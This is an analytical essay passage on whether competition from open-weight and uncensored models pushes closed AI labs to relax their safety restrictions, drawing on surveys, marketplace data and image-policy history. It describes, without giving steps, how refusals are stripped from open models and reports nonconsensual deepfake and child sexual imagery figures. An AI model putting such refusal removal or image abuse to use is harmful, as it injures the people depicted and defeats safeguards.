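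where *n* is the provider's safety investment (not the number of teams, as in the race model) and *k* is the company's own. The cost that would remain with perfect training is *a*, and *b* measures how much the company loses from avoidable failures. The exponent *ρ* is less than 1 because the provider's general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own data. A higher *β* means that failures become rarer more quickly as training increases.

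Each company has a target for total safety and makes up any shortfall left by the provider. If the target is 10 and the provider contributes 4, the company adds 6. If the provider contributes 12, the company adds nothing and total safety is 12. The target is higher when failures harm the company more.

Competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A company with fewer failures has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each invests partly to get ahead of the others. But competition also reduces profits, which makes investing less worthwhile, so adding a company to a market with few of them can lower total safety. The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees.

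#### Why an open-weight model changes only the fee

Tsoy considers open-weight models in a short appendix. There, companies can fall back on a free model, which lowers the fee they will accept but leaves the provider's safety investment unchanged.

Suppose a closed model is worth 100 to a company if the provider invests little in safety and 120 if it invests a lot. The company would get nothing without a deal, and the two sides split the gain from a deal equally. The fee is then 50 or 60, so the provider earns 10 more by investing a lot.

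Now suppose an open-weight model would be worth 70 to the company. The gain from a deal with the provider falls to 50 if the provider invests a lot and 30 if it doesn't, so the fee falls to 25 or 15. The provider earns much less than before, but investing a lot still raises its fee by 10. It will make the investment if that costs less than 10 per customer, just as it would have without the open-weight model.

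This reasoning fails once the open-weight model is good enough to rule out a deal at the lower safety level. If the open-weight model were worth 110, the provider couldn't charge anything for the less safe model and could charge only 5 for the safer one, so the investment would earn 5 instead of 10. If it were worth more than 120, the provider couldn't sell either model. Tsoy avoids these cases by assuming that both sides profit from a deal.

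Companies that adopt the open-weight model generally end up with less total safety, because they no longer benefit from the provider's additional work. In the example with a target of 10, a company that switches from a provider contributing 12 would train its open-weight model only up to 10. Open-weight competition could therefore lower the average safety of the AI in use even if no closed lab changes its standards.

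#### When the buyer bears no cost

Tsoy's result depends heavily on the assumption that buyers pay for the model's failures. If *b* is zero, companies have no reason to invest in safety and the provider cannot raise its fee by making the model safer, so neither adds any safety training, with or without an open-weight alternative. Tsoy studies smaller failures, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

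Another assumption is that further safety investment never makes the AI model less useful. This is reasonable for a travel agency that wants accurate answers, but some consumers want what a restriction blocks. Suppose a strict model is worth 100 to such a consumer and a loose one is worth 120. If the provider and consumer bargained as before, the provider would earn 10 more by loosening its restrictions, whether or not the consumer had an open-weight model worth 70. The provider would therefore have a motive to loosen them even without open-weight competition.

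But consumers usually pay a posted price instead of bargaining. In the worked example, where closed rivals held the price fixed, the lab gained nothing by loosening its restrictions until the open-weight model arrived. So Tsoy's reassuring result applies best to large business contracts in which the buyer wants the safeguard, and rather poorly to a consumer app whose users want it removed.

Making the provider liable may do little to change this. Tsoy finds that if the law moves existing liability from the companies to the provider, the provider passes the cost on through higher fees and total safety stays the same. New liability, for harm that nobody in the market previously paid for, raises investment if training can prevent most of that harm. If it can't, the liability mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall.

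### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle inspections show what can happen when customers want leniency that harms other people. New York State leaves emissions tests to private garages and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. The owner saves on repairs and the garage keeps a customer, while people nearby breathe the pollution.

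Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for neighborhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

Each additional competitor raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars fail, this means roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, which gave stations good reason to be lenient.

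Several comparisons suggest that competition itself raised pass rates, rather than garages clustering where people look after their cars better. Stations that test only their own fleets, such as those run by police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Each competitor added about 0.25 percentage points to the pass rate for cars built before 2001, but close to zero for newer ones. The older cars were easier to pass fraudulently because the rules allowed them more incomplete readings from the car's computer. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

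New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. With no competitors nearby, new stations were stricter than established ones, passing about one percentage point fewer cars. Bennett and colleagues estimate that a new station becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five competitors nearby.

The closest parallel in AI is a consumer who wants forbidden output from a lab that can't easily change its price. Like the garages, the lab has more reason to be lenient with customers who might leave. But a lab that openly permits more has to defend its decision to journalists, regulators and its other customers, while a garage can keep its leniency secret. A lab that can change its price could also keep customers by lowering it, which New York's garages could not do for tests.

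The study measures the effect of adding one ordinary competitor that charges the same price and has the same legal duties. An uncensored open-weight model is a more extreme rival, since it seldom refuses and nobody inspects how people use it. The effect of an extra garage was also small compared with the cheating found in earlier studies. Those studies, mostly of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Much of the leniency therefore probably has little to do with how many rivals are nearby.

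### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays the rating agency, and investors use the rating for free. Borrowers want high ratings, but investors lose money if the ratings are too generous. For decades, two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business. Then the share of corporate bond ratings issued by a competitor, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

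Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare how the two older agencies behaved under more and less competition between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, firms' ratings averaged 0.19 steps higher, as though about one firm in five had moved up a step. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same firms over time and adjusted for their finances, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker.

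Ratings also became less useful for predicting which firms would default. Where Fitch had a small market share, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

Becker and Milbourn prefer the explanation that accurate ratings protect a rating agency's future profits. If a new competitor will take some of those profits anyway, the agency has less to lose by damaging its reputation. Similarly, an open-weight model that reduced a closed lab's expected profits could also reduce what the lab would lose in a scandal, even if the model's safety restrictions were as strict as the lab's.

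Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the original finding. In *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The effect may also depend on who pays the new competitor. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which is paid by investors, began covering the same firms.

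Ratings of governments are harder to explain this way. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share between 2000 and 2016, but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seemed fairly lenient, so the older agencies did not simply copy it. Regulatory pressure also weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

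The comparison with AI is imperfect mainly because borrowers can't avoid the older agencies. Moody's and S&P rate almost all publicly issued corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays, while an AI user can stop using closed models altogether. Some AI mistakes also come to light much sooner than a bad rating, which may take ten years to be discovered. An offensive image, for example, can embarrass a lab within hours. Help with a cyberattack is more like the bad rating, since the victim may never learn which AI model the attacker used.

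### What business customers pay for

Business customers could make loosening restrictions unprofitable if they choose AI suppliers partly for their safeguards. The best evidence would be a study that offered companies similar AI models with different restrictions and recorded which they bought. Nobody appears to have published one. The available evidence is indirect and suggests that convenience and price matter more to these customers than safeguards.

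PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note for investors, attributes the company's ability to keep large customers mostly to integration. Its coding tool, Claude Code, had 54 percent of the business market for AI coding and is part of many customers' software pipelines and compliance procedures. The analysts expect a lead on benchmarks to fade within months but the cost of switching to last longer. They judge that open-weight models don't offer the same integration and support.

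Compliance procedures suggest that some customers care about safeguards, because a bank, for example, may have to show how it controls the software it uses. But these procedures also make it hard to switch suppliers. A customer that stays with a lab because approving another supplier would take months might also stay if the lab loosened its restrictions, so its staying is weak evidence that it values those restrictions. Some businesses also care more about price than about safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

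Anthropic has more reason than most companies to tell investors that safety attracts customers. Yet *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed newsletter post about the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, finds that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. One would not expect this from a company whose customers would reward it for acting alone, although investors may simply worry more about the costs.

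The filing does list the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the company's risk factors, Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). But companies list many unlikely dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this shows little about how many customers Anthropic would lose in a scandal.

Even strong business demand would protect some restrictions much better than others. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its clients or invent loan terms. It has much less reason to pay for a restriction that stops a stranger from using the same AI model to design a pathogen, unless it fears that a disaster would lead the government to shut the model down. A cybersecurity company may want its supplier to remove restrictions on hacking because they block its work.

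## How many users want fewer restrictions and whether they leave

The first three premises of the revenue argument are that many users want things closed models refuse to do, that open-weight models do those things well enough, and that these users leave or could leave. Nobody has measured all of this directly, but researchers have counted uncensored models, surveyed users and tracked which models people use on online marketplaces. Judging by their figures, refusals seem to bother a sizable minority of users, but price has probably moved much more work to open-weight models than refusals have.

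### The supply of uncensored models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models that people published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Others made 8,164 compressed copies of these, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the models and did not check the results against human judgments, so the counts are approximate.

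The makers seem to be mostly individuals and small teams. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 of them, and 61 percent had published only one model. Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the copies. One of those accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate.

Removing a model's refusals is cheap, and it has taken very little skill since a free tool automated the process in late 2025. Makers published about 89 original uncensored models per month before the tool appeared and about 338 per month afterward.

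Altered versions can appear within a day of a release. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight gpt-oss models for more safety testing. It released them on 5 August, having concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. PromptLayer, a site that catalogs AI models, dates one uncensored version of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to 6 August and another, built from the first, to 7 August. Hundreds have followed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

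Far fewer people seem to download these versions than the original. The one from 6 August had about 40,000 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026, according to DEV.co. Free2AITools' *Gpt Oss 20b* lists 8.2 million for the original, probably over a similar period. Of two other uncensored versions, one had 52,000 downloads on PromptLayer's list and the other had 57,000 on Hugging Face. Together, the three had less than 2 percent as many downloads as the original. The share of users with uncensored versions is probably higher, because there are hundreds of other such versions and a company's servers may download the original many times, while a hobbyist may download an altered version once.

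*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 collections of uncensored text models on Hugging Face, with a combined 43.1 million downloads. A single ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million. The count excludes image generators, which people alter more routinely. New uncensored models tended to appear in waves after major open-weight releases. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. The studies used different search methods, and the fourfold gap between their download totals is a good reason not to rely much on either figure.

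Uncensored models answer most forbidden requests. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 19 percent for unaltered ones. But a model can comply and still give a poor answer. About two-fifths of the models in 10a Labs' count have 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop and far smaller than the best open-weight models. Removing refusals can also affect a model's judgment. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), altered versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen bet on a rise more often than the originals did, by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen.

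Some users don't need an altered model to avoid refusals. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2, as Z.ai released it, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in one safety evaluation. Downloads of uncensored models therefore understate how many people could use open-weight models to avoid refusals.

### Complaints about refusals

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, collected 388 survey responses from users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. They recruited mainly through Reddit forums about AI and professional networks, so the sample leans toward enthusiasts. About four in five respondents used AI daily. Respondents rated each assistant they had used and scored nine possible reasons for choosing it, including its content policy. They also described in their own words the limitation of chat models that frustrated them most.

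Of the 170 people who answered that last question, 26, or 15.3 percent, complained about censorship or content filtering. False information was the only more common complaint, at 22.4 percent. Awan and colleagues sorted the answers themselves, without an independent check, and they treat the percentages as a rough guide to what bothers people.

Some of these complaints are about refusals of legitimate requests, which a more accurate classifier could reduce without looser restrictions. When Awan and colleagues asked which feature people most wanted, the four most common answers were image and video generation, longer memory, better accuracy, and web access with sources, not fewer refusals.

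Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, attracted people who care about censorship. Its users rated content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, at 3.69 out of 5, higher than for any other assistant. But their average satisfaction was 3.50, compared with 3.78 for ChatGPT and DeepSeek and 3.80 for Claude. Only 26 people rated Grok, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Grok's appeal shows that users who want fewer refusals can get them from another closed lab as well as from open-weight models.

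Most people in this survey could easily leave an assistant, since 82 percent already used at least two. But many could also take a refused request to another assistant and keep their subscription. Awan and colleagues asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. Of 69 ChatGPT subscribers, 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor and 15 percent said they would stop using AI. The survey did not include an equivalent question about refusals.

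### Role-play on open-weight models

OpenRouter is an online marketplace where people can use hundreds of open-weight and closed models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes OpenRouter traffic totaling more than 100 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Its authors work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

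By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic. About 52 percent of that third was role-play, in which the model plays a character in a story or conversation, and another 15 to 20 percent was programming.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open-weight models partly for their weaker content filters. But they saw only the labels that an automated system had given to a small sample of conversations, not the conversations themselves. Their role-play category combines games, character dialogue and adult material, so it includes much that closed models allow. Tunguz (2025), an investor who writes about software, reports that role-play was the most common use of Google's models on OpenRouter, at 25 percent. It made up 10 percent of the use of Anthropic's models and 80 percent of DeepSeek's. Tunguz attributes role-players' choice of model to cost.

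In May 2025, closed models handled about 70 percent of role-play on OpenRouter, roughly the same as their average share of all traffic there over the year. Role-players apparently weren't much more likely than anyone else to choose an open-weight model, even though the main closed labs already restricted explicit material. By November, closed models' share of role-play had fallen to 42 percent, most likely because open-weight models had become better or cheaper. The 200 frustrated customers in the worked example left a strict lab for the same reason.

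### Why people choose open-weight models

Price is the most obvious reason for switching to open-weight models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that they cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same intelligence. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

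Some users choose open-weight models for privacy. People who run a model on their own computer don't have to send their text to anyone, and some organizations have to keep their data on their own premises. Other users want a model that no supplier can withdraw or change, or one they can train on their own data. Loosening safety restrictions wouldn't win back customers who left for any of these reasons, or for a lower price.

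Fewer refusals matter to some role-players and novelists, and to security teams whose work closed models block. Even they may have other reasons to choose an open-weight model. Someone who writes erotic fiction at home, for example, may like that the model is free and private as well as permissive. If a closed lab began to allow erotica, this writer would still have to pay and let the company process the text.

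#### An estimate for late 2025

Nobody has published a breakdown of these reasons, but the OpenRouter figures allow a rough estimate. Of every 100 tokens, open-weight models handled about 33, of which 17 were role-play. Those 17 were 58 percent of all role-play tokens, so role-play made up about 30 of every 100 tokens overall.

| Use | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
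| Role-play | 30 | 17 | 58% |
| Everything else | 70 | 16 | 23% |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 33% |

If role-players had chosen open-weight models only as often as everyone else did, they would have used them for 7 tokens instead of 17. Something about role-play accounts for the other 10, or about 30 percent of all open-weight use. Refusals may be one reason, but role-players also tend to pay their own bills and may be more sensitive to price than businesses are. If price explains half of the difference and refusals explain the other half, refusals account for about 15 percent of open-weight use on OpenRouter.

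The estimate combines averages over several months with figures from the end of the year. It also leaves out people who switched because of refusals in other kinds of work, such as security, and including them could raise the figure. But people who use a marketplace with hundreds of models are probably more willing to switch than the average customer, so the figure for the whole market could be much lower.

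#### The shift in 2026

Refusals probably explain a smaller share of open-weight use now. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 and 23 percent by July. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put open-weight models at 69 percent of the traffic that could be matched to a named model.

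A shift this large is hard to attribute to role-play. Programming already made up more than half of all OpenRouter traffic in late 2025, and coding requests are much longer than other requests. Software agents also make many requests per task, so a cheaper model saves a lot of money. Some of the new traffic may still come from people avoiding refusals, but no one has published role-play figures for 2026 that would show how much.

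A falling share also doesn't mean that customers left. The four labs' closed models handled nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January, but their share fell because all other traffic grew more than fifteenfold. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some model releases mainly attract new use, while others mainly take use from competitors.

### What closed labs lose

Closed labs can lose a lot of traffic without losing much money. In 2025, closed models accounted for about 80 percent of use on OpenRouter but 96 percent of revenue, according to research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue (ITPro, *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*). Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models (MIT Sloan, citing the same research).

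These prices allow a rough estimate of how much revenue closed labs would have gained from the extra role-play. Suppose closed models had won back all 10 of those tokens, regardless of why users had taken them elsewhere. If those users had kept using as much at the higher price, closed models would have handled 77 tokens instead of 67, and their revenue would have risen by about 15 percent.

Few hobbyists would use as much at eight times the price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when the price of a model falls by 1 percent, use rises by slightly more than 1 percent, so total spending hardly changes. If role-players responded the same way, they would spend about as much on closed models as they had on open-weight ones and get much less text. Closed labs' revenue would then rise by only about 2 percent, and that gain would have to outweigh any harm to the lab's reputation and the loss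 of any ordinary customers who left. The 2 percent is a rough figure because it relies on an estimate that Demirer and colleagues call preliminary and that covers only short-run responses.

An economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, also predicts that the customers who leave are worth the least. Users who get little value from AI choose the cheap open-weight option, while those who get a lot from it stay with premium models. The closed lab's best response is to cut prices for the users in between.

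#### How investors reacted

Stock prices give some idea of how much investors think open-weight models threaten closed labs. Taboga compared how stock prices reacted to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500, the main American stock index, fell by 1.5 percent both times, but different companies' shares fell the most each time.

After DeepSeek released R1, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent. Taboga argues that investors were reacting to DeepSeek's low reported costs, which suggested that AI companies would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3's release, shares fell most at two other Chinese developers of open-weight models, with Z.ai (which trades as Zhipu) down 35 percent and MiniMax down 17 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, but futures tied to their value fell only 5.0 percent for OpenAI and 1.8 percent for Anthropic.

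Taboga's explanation is that the large American labs sell a whole service, including tools, computing capacity, support and contracts, while a competitor that publishes weights supplies only one part of it. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days because it lacked capacity. But company earnings and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran also moved markets that week, and the futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may not be very informative. Taboga therefore does not claim that the releases caused the price changes.

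Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, long-term US government bond yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about the same amount for open ones. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, though Björkegren cannot say why. Shares of US technology companies closely tied to AI may have done worse around open releases, but those results were too noisy to be conclusive.

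Even a clear fall in a closed lab's value would not show that refusals were driving customers away, because share prices reflect everything investors learn from a release. Both R1 and Kimi K3 stood out mainly for their ability and price.

### Whether the demand is growing

The market for unrestricted models may well be small and separate from the market for closed ones. Someone who runs a free model at home may never have paid a closed lab. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Hosting companies could easily have offered more if many customers had been willing to pay.

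Software built on uncensored models also seems to have a small audience. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and users had bookmarked them an average of about seven times each. General chatbots made up 37 percent of the projects, and sexual role-play and storytelling about 6 percent. 10a Labs judged a quarter of the projects to be explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or for writing malware. A closed lab would ban the users of these malicious projects, so losing them gives it no reason to loosen its restrictions.

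The supply of uncensored models is growing. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). But this is weak evidence of growing demand, because one person with an automated tool can produce many models that hardly anybody uses.

The number of new software projects is better evidence of demand. It rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the automated tool appeared, while uncensored models were becoming much easier to download and run. Some people had probably wanted such models earlier but found them too much trouble to set up. Closed models also lost role-play use during 2025, which suggests growing demand, although lower prices could explain much of that loss.

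Marketplace data don't include people who run models themselves. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 175,000 computers in 130 countries that run open-weight models and are reachable from the public internet. About 23,000 of them account for most of the activity. Many more models run on machines that outsiders can't see. Nobody knows how much of this use involves requests that a closed model would refuse.

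Some companies now sell convenient access to unrestricted models. Venice.ai paid the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to make one for it, and sells an uncensored text model for $0.20 per million input tokens. It also resells GPT, Claude and Gemini, so its customers can switch to an uncensored model only for requests that a closed model refuses.

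## Image generators and adult content

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It could depict celebrities and naked people, and anyone with a good graphics card could run it at home. OpenAI's closed model, DALL-E 2, refused such requests and still had a waiting list. Within six weeks, OpenAI dropped the waiting list and relaxed a rule about faces.

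Image generation offers the earliest test of whether an unrestricted open-weight model leads closed labs to permit more. The timing of OpenAI's rule changes is consistent with such an effect, but the rules it kept are at least as informative as the ones it changed.

### DALL-E 2 before and after Stable Diffusion

OpenAI first gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL·E 2 in March 2022, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Hany Farid, an early user and digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalls in AIhub's *Text-to-image AI* (2022) that the rules excluded nudity, hate, violence and identifiable people. To prevent deception, OpenAI also rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, as it explained in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

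Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates Stable Diffusion's public release to 22 August. OpenAI made changes both before and after it:

| Date in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 May | OpenAI begins admitting up to 1,000 new users a week |
| 21 June | It lets users share realistic images of invented faces |
| 20 July | It starts inviting a million people from the waiting list |
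| 22 August | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion |
| About 19 September | OpenAI lets users edit photos of real faces |
| 28 September | It removes the waiting list |
| 3 November | It opens DALL-E to software developers |

OpenAI had been widening access to DALL-E 2 for months before it ended the waiting list. A month before Stable Diffusion came out, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) promised places to a million people, and 1.5 million were using the model by the time the list ended. Competition may have led OpenAI to end the list sooner, but the company was already moving in that direction.

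OpenAI's stated reason was that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and that it had new ways to catch misuse. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued in The Washington Post's *AI can now create any image in seconds* (2022) that a developer has to learn "from contact with reality". Neither explanation included competition, though a company has little reason to credit its competitors. The Post reported that newer companies, some with open code, had eroded OpenAI's ability to lead by example.

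If competitors did hurry OpenAI, Midjourney, a closed image generator, was one of them. It was already public, and an entrant used it to win an art competition at the Colorado State Fair that August. Its customers didn't need a powerful computer. The blogger Tsai quoted a user who liked Midjourney's unlimited plan at $30 a month and noted that Stable Diffusion was free, while OpenAI charged $15 for 115 requests. These complaints were about price, not refusals.

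Google and Meta had built similar generators and faced the same free competitor, but both held them back, saying the generators weren't ready for the public. Competition from an open-weight model was evidently not enough on its own to make a cautious company release its product. But unlike Google and Meta, OpenAI already had paying customers to lose.

#### The rule about faces

OpenAI relaxed its rule against editing real faces in DALL-E four weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. The company told users by email that many of them missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and editing family photos, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022). A reconstructive surgeon had used DALL-E to help patients picture their results.

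A ban on all realistic faces blocks many harmless requests, so replacing it with filters against sexual, political and violent edits could have made OpenAI's restrictions more accurate. The change probably also loosened them somewhat. OpenAI still required users to have the consent of anyone in a photo they uploaded, but PetaPixel could not tell how the company would enforce this. Some edits made without consent, which the old ban would have stopped, almost certainly got through.

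OpenAI kept the rules that Stable Diffusion most obviously lacked. It still prohibited pictures of celebrities and politicians, and it said it had strengthened its filters against sexual content. If OpenAI had mainly feared losing customers to an unrestricted model, it would have had the most reason to relax these rules. In 2022, the companies appear to have competed much more over access and price than over permissiveness.

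Farid made a version of the baseline argument at the time, telling the broadcaster KQED that it had taken about an hour to get Stable Diffusion running and that OpenAI's careful safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore". OpenAI evidently did not conclude that it could drop them, since it kept refusing to depict public figures until 2025.

### Stability AI filters its own model

Stability AI left most decisions to its users at first. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use. The software included a safety classifier that users could readily adjust. Politicians soon objected, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute discussed a call for the US government to act against such models, with export controls if necessary.

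In November 2022 Stability released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after using an automated filter to remove adult images from its training data. The new version was worse at generating nudity, depicting celebrities and imitating artists, and many users were angry. Meyer (2022) covered the controversy within a week in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*.

Stability released version 2.1 two weeks after 2.0. The company said its filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them. It said it had therefore made the filter less aggressive, though the filter still removed most adult material. Users' complaints clearly had an effect, but much of the change corrected the filter's mistakes.

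Stability also couldn't make anyone adopt the filtered versions. In early 2025, the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face were version 1.5, which predates the filter, and a later model called XL. Users may have had other reasons to stay with version 1.5, such as its modest hardware needs and many third-party add-ons. Still, an open-weight developer that adds restrictions has to compete with its own earlier releases. OpenAI can avoid this by switching off its old models.

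Stability tried again in July 2025, this time by changing its terms of use to ban sexually explicit images. Civitai, a large website for sharing image models, removed Stability's core models from its online generator to comply, as it explained in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). People with copies on their own computers could ignore the new terms.

### Deepfake models in numbers

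Many people have used open-weight image generators to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, each designed to depict a particular person. Most were on Civitai. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

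Hawkins and colleagues examined 2,000 of the variants more closely and found that 96 percent depicted identifiable women, with no sign that the women had consented. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many descriptions implied a sexual purpose, although Civitai prohibited explicit images of real people. New variants appeared faster after August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open-weight generator.

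Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, searched Civitai using a different label and found a similar number. By January 2025, they found 33,804 add-ons that depicted real people, about 15 percent of all add-ons on the site. They identified 8,243 of these people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men.

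Wagner and Cetinic also found that the adult share of images posted to Civitai rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. Their measure seems to include everything above the equivalent of a PG film rating, and automated classifiers tend to rate pictures of women as more explicit than they are. The pornographic share may therefore have been much lower than 80 percent, but the increase is large.

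These figures show high demand for images that closed labs refuse to make, and open-weight models meet that demand. But a closed lab could not openly sell sexual images of women who have not consented, and would have to ban customers who asked for them. It could realistically win back only the customers who want legal adult material or harmless pictures of public figures.

### OpenAI's image policy of March 2025

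In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT and relaxed its rules. Users could now make realistic pictures of public figures, who could opt out. OpenAI wanted to "maximise creative freedom" and claimed that a million people had signed up in one hour, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, described the policy as a move away from blanket refusals and toward preventing specific real-world harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that the policy may also have been a response to xAI's closed Grok 3, which already placed almost no restrictions on images, and to many American politicians' turn against content moderation.

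The policy loosened at least one restriction, on realistic pictures of politicians, which OpenAI had previously treated as a means of deception. An opt-out doesn't protect a person who hasn't heard of it. *OpenAI Has Improved Its Image Gen* (Furze, 2025) tested the new generator and found that it still had guardrails, though more relaxed ones than earlier versions of DALL-E. Furze accepted that Stable Diffusion had already flooded the internet with AI pornography, but argued that Altman's position gave offensive images a legitimacy they had lacked. On that view, the baseline argument fails because it matters who provides the help, even when it is available elsewhere.

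Few people attributed the change to open-weight models. The blog post *OpenAI and the Flexible Copyright* came close when it suggested that pressure from Chinese products, including DeepSeek, might be the cause. But DeepSeek's best-known model at the time, R1, generated only text.

Stable Diffusion had depicted public figures since August 2022, but OpenAI kept its ban on such images for another two and a half years. It dropped the ban about seven months after xAI began letting Grok users make them. This timing also makes a loss of customers to open-weight models a weaker explanation than either competition from Grok or a change in OpenAI's view of what users should be free to make. Nothing OpenAI has published shows which of those two mattered more. Open-weight development may still have contributed indirectly, because Grok's first image tool used a model from Black Forest Labs.

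### Grok's permissive image tools

xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has been more permissive than the other large American labs. Grok has a "spicy" mode for sexual images, and in late 2025 the social network X, also Musk's, built Grok's image editor into its service. A user could take a photo from someone else's post, sexualize it and share the result without leaving X, as Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, explains.

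The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualized images on X in ten days around the new year, about 23,000 of them depicting children. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that includes this estimate.

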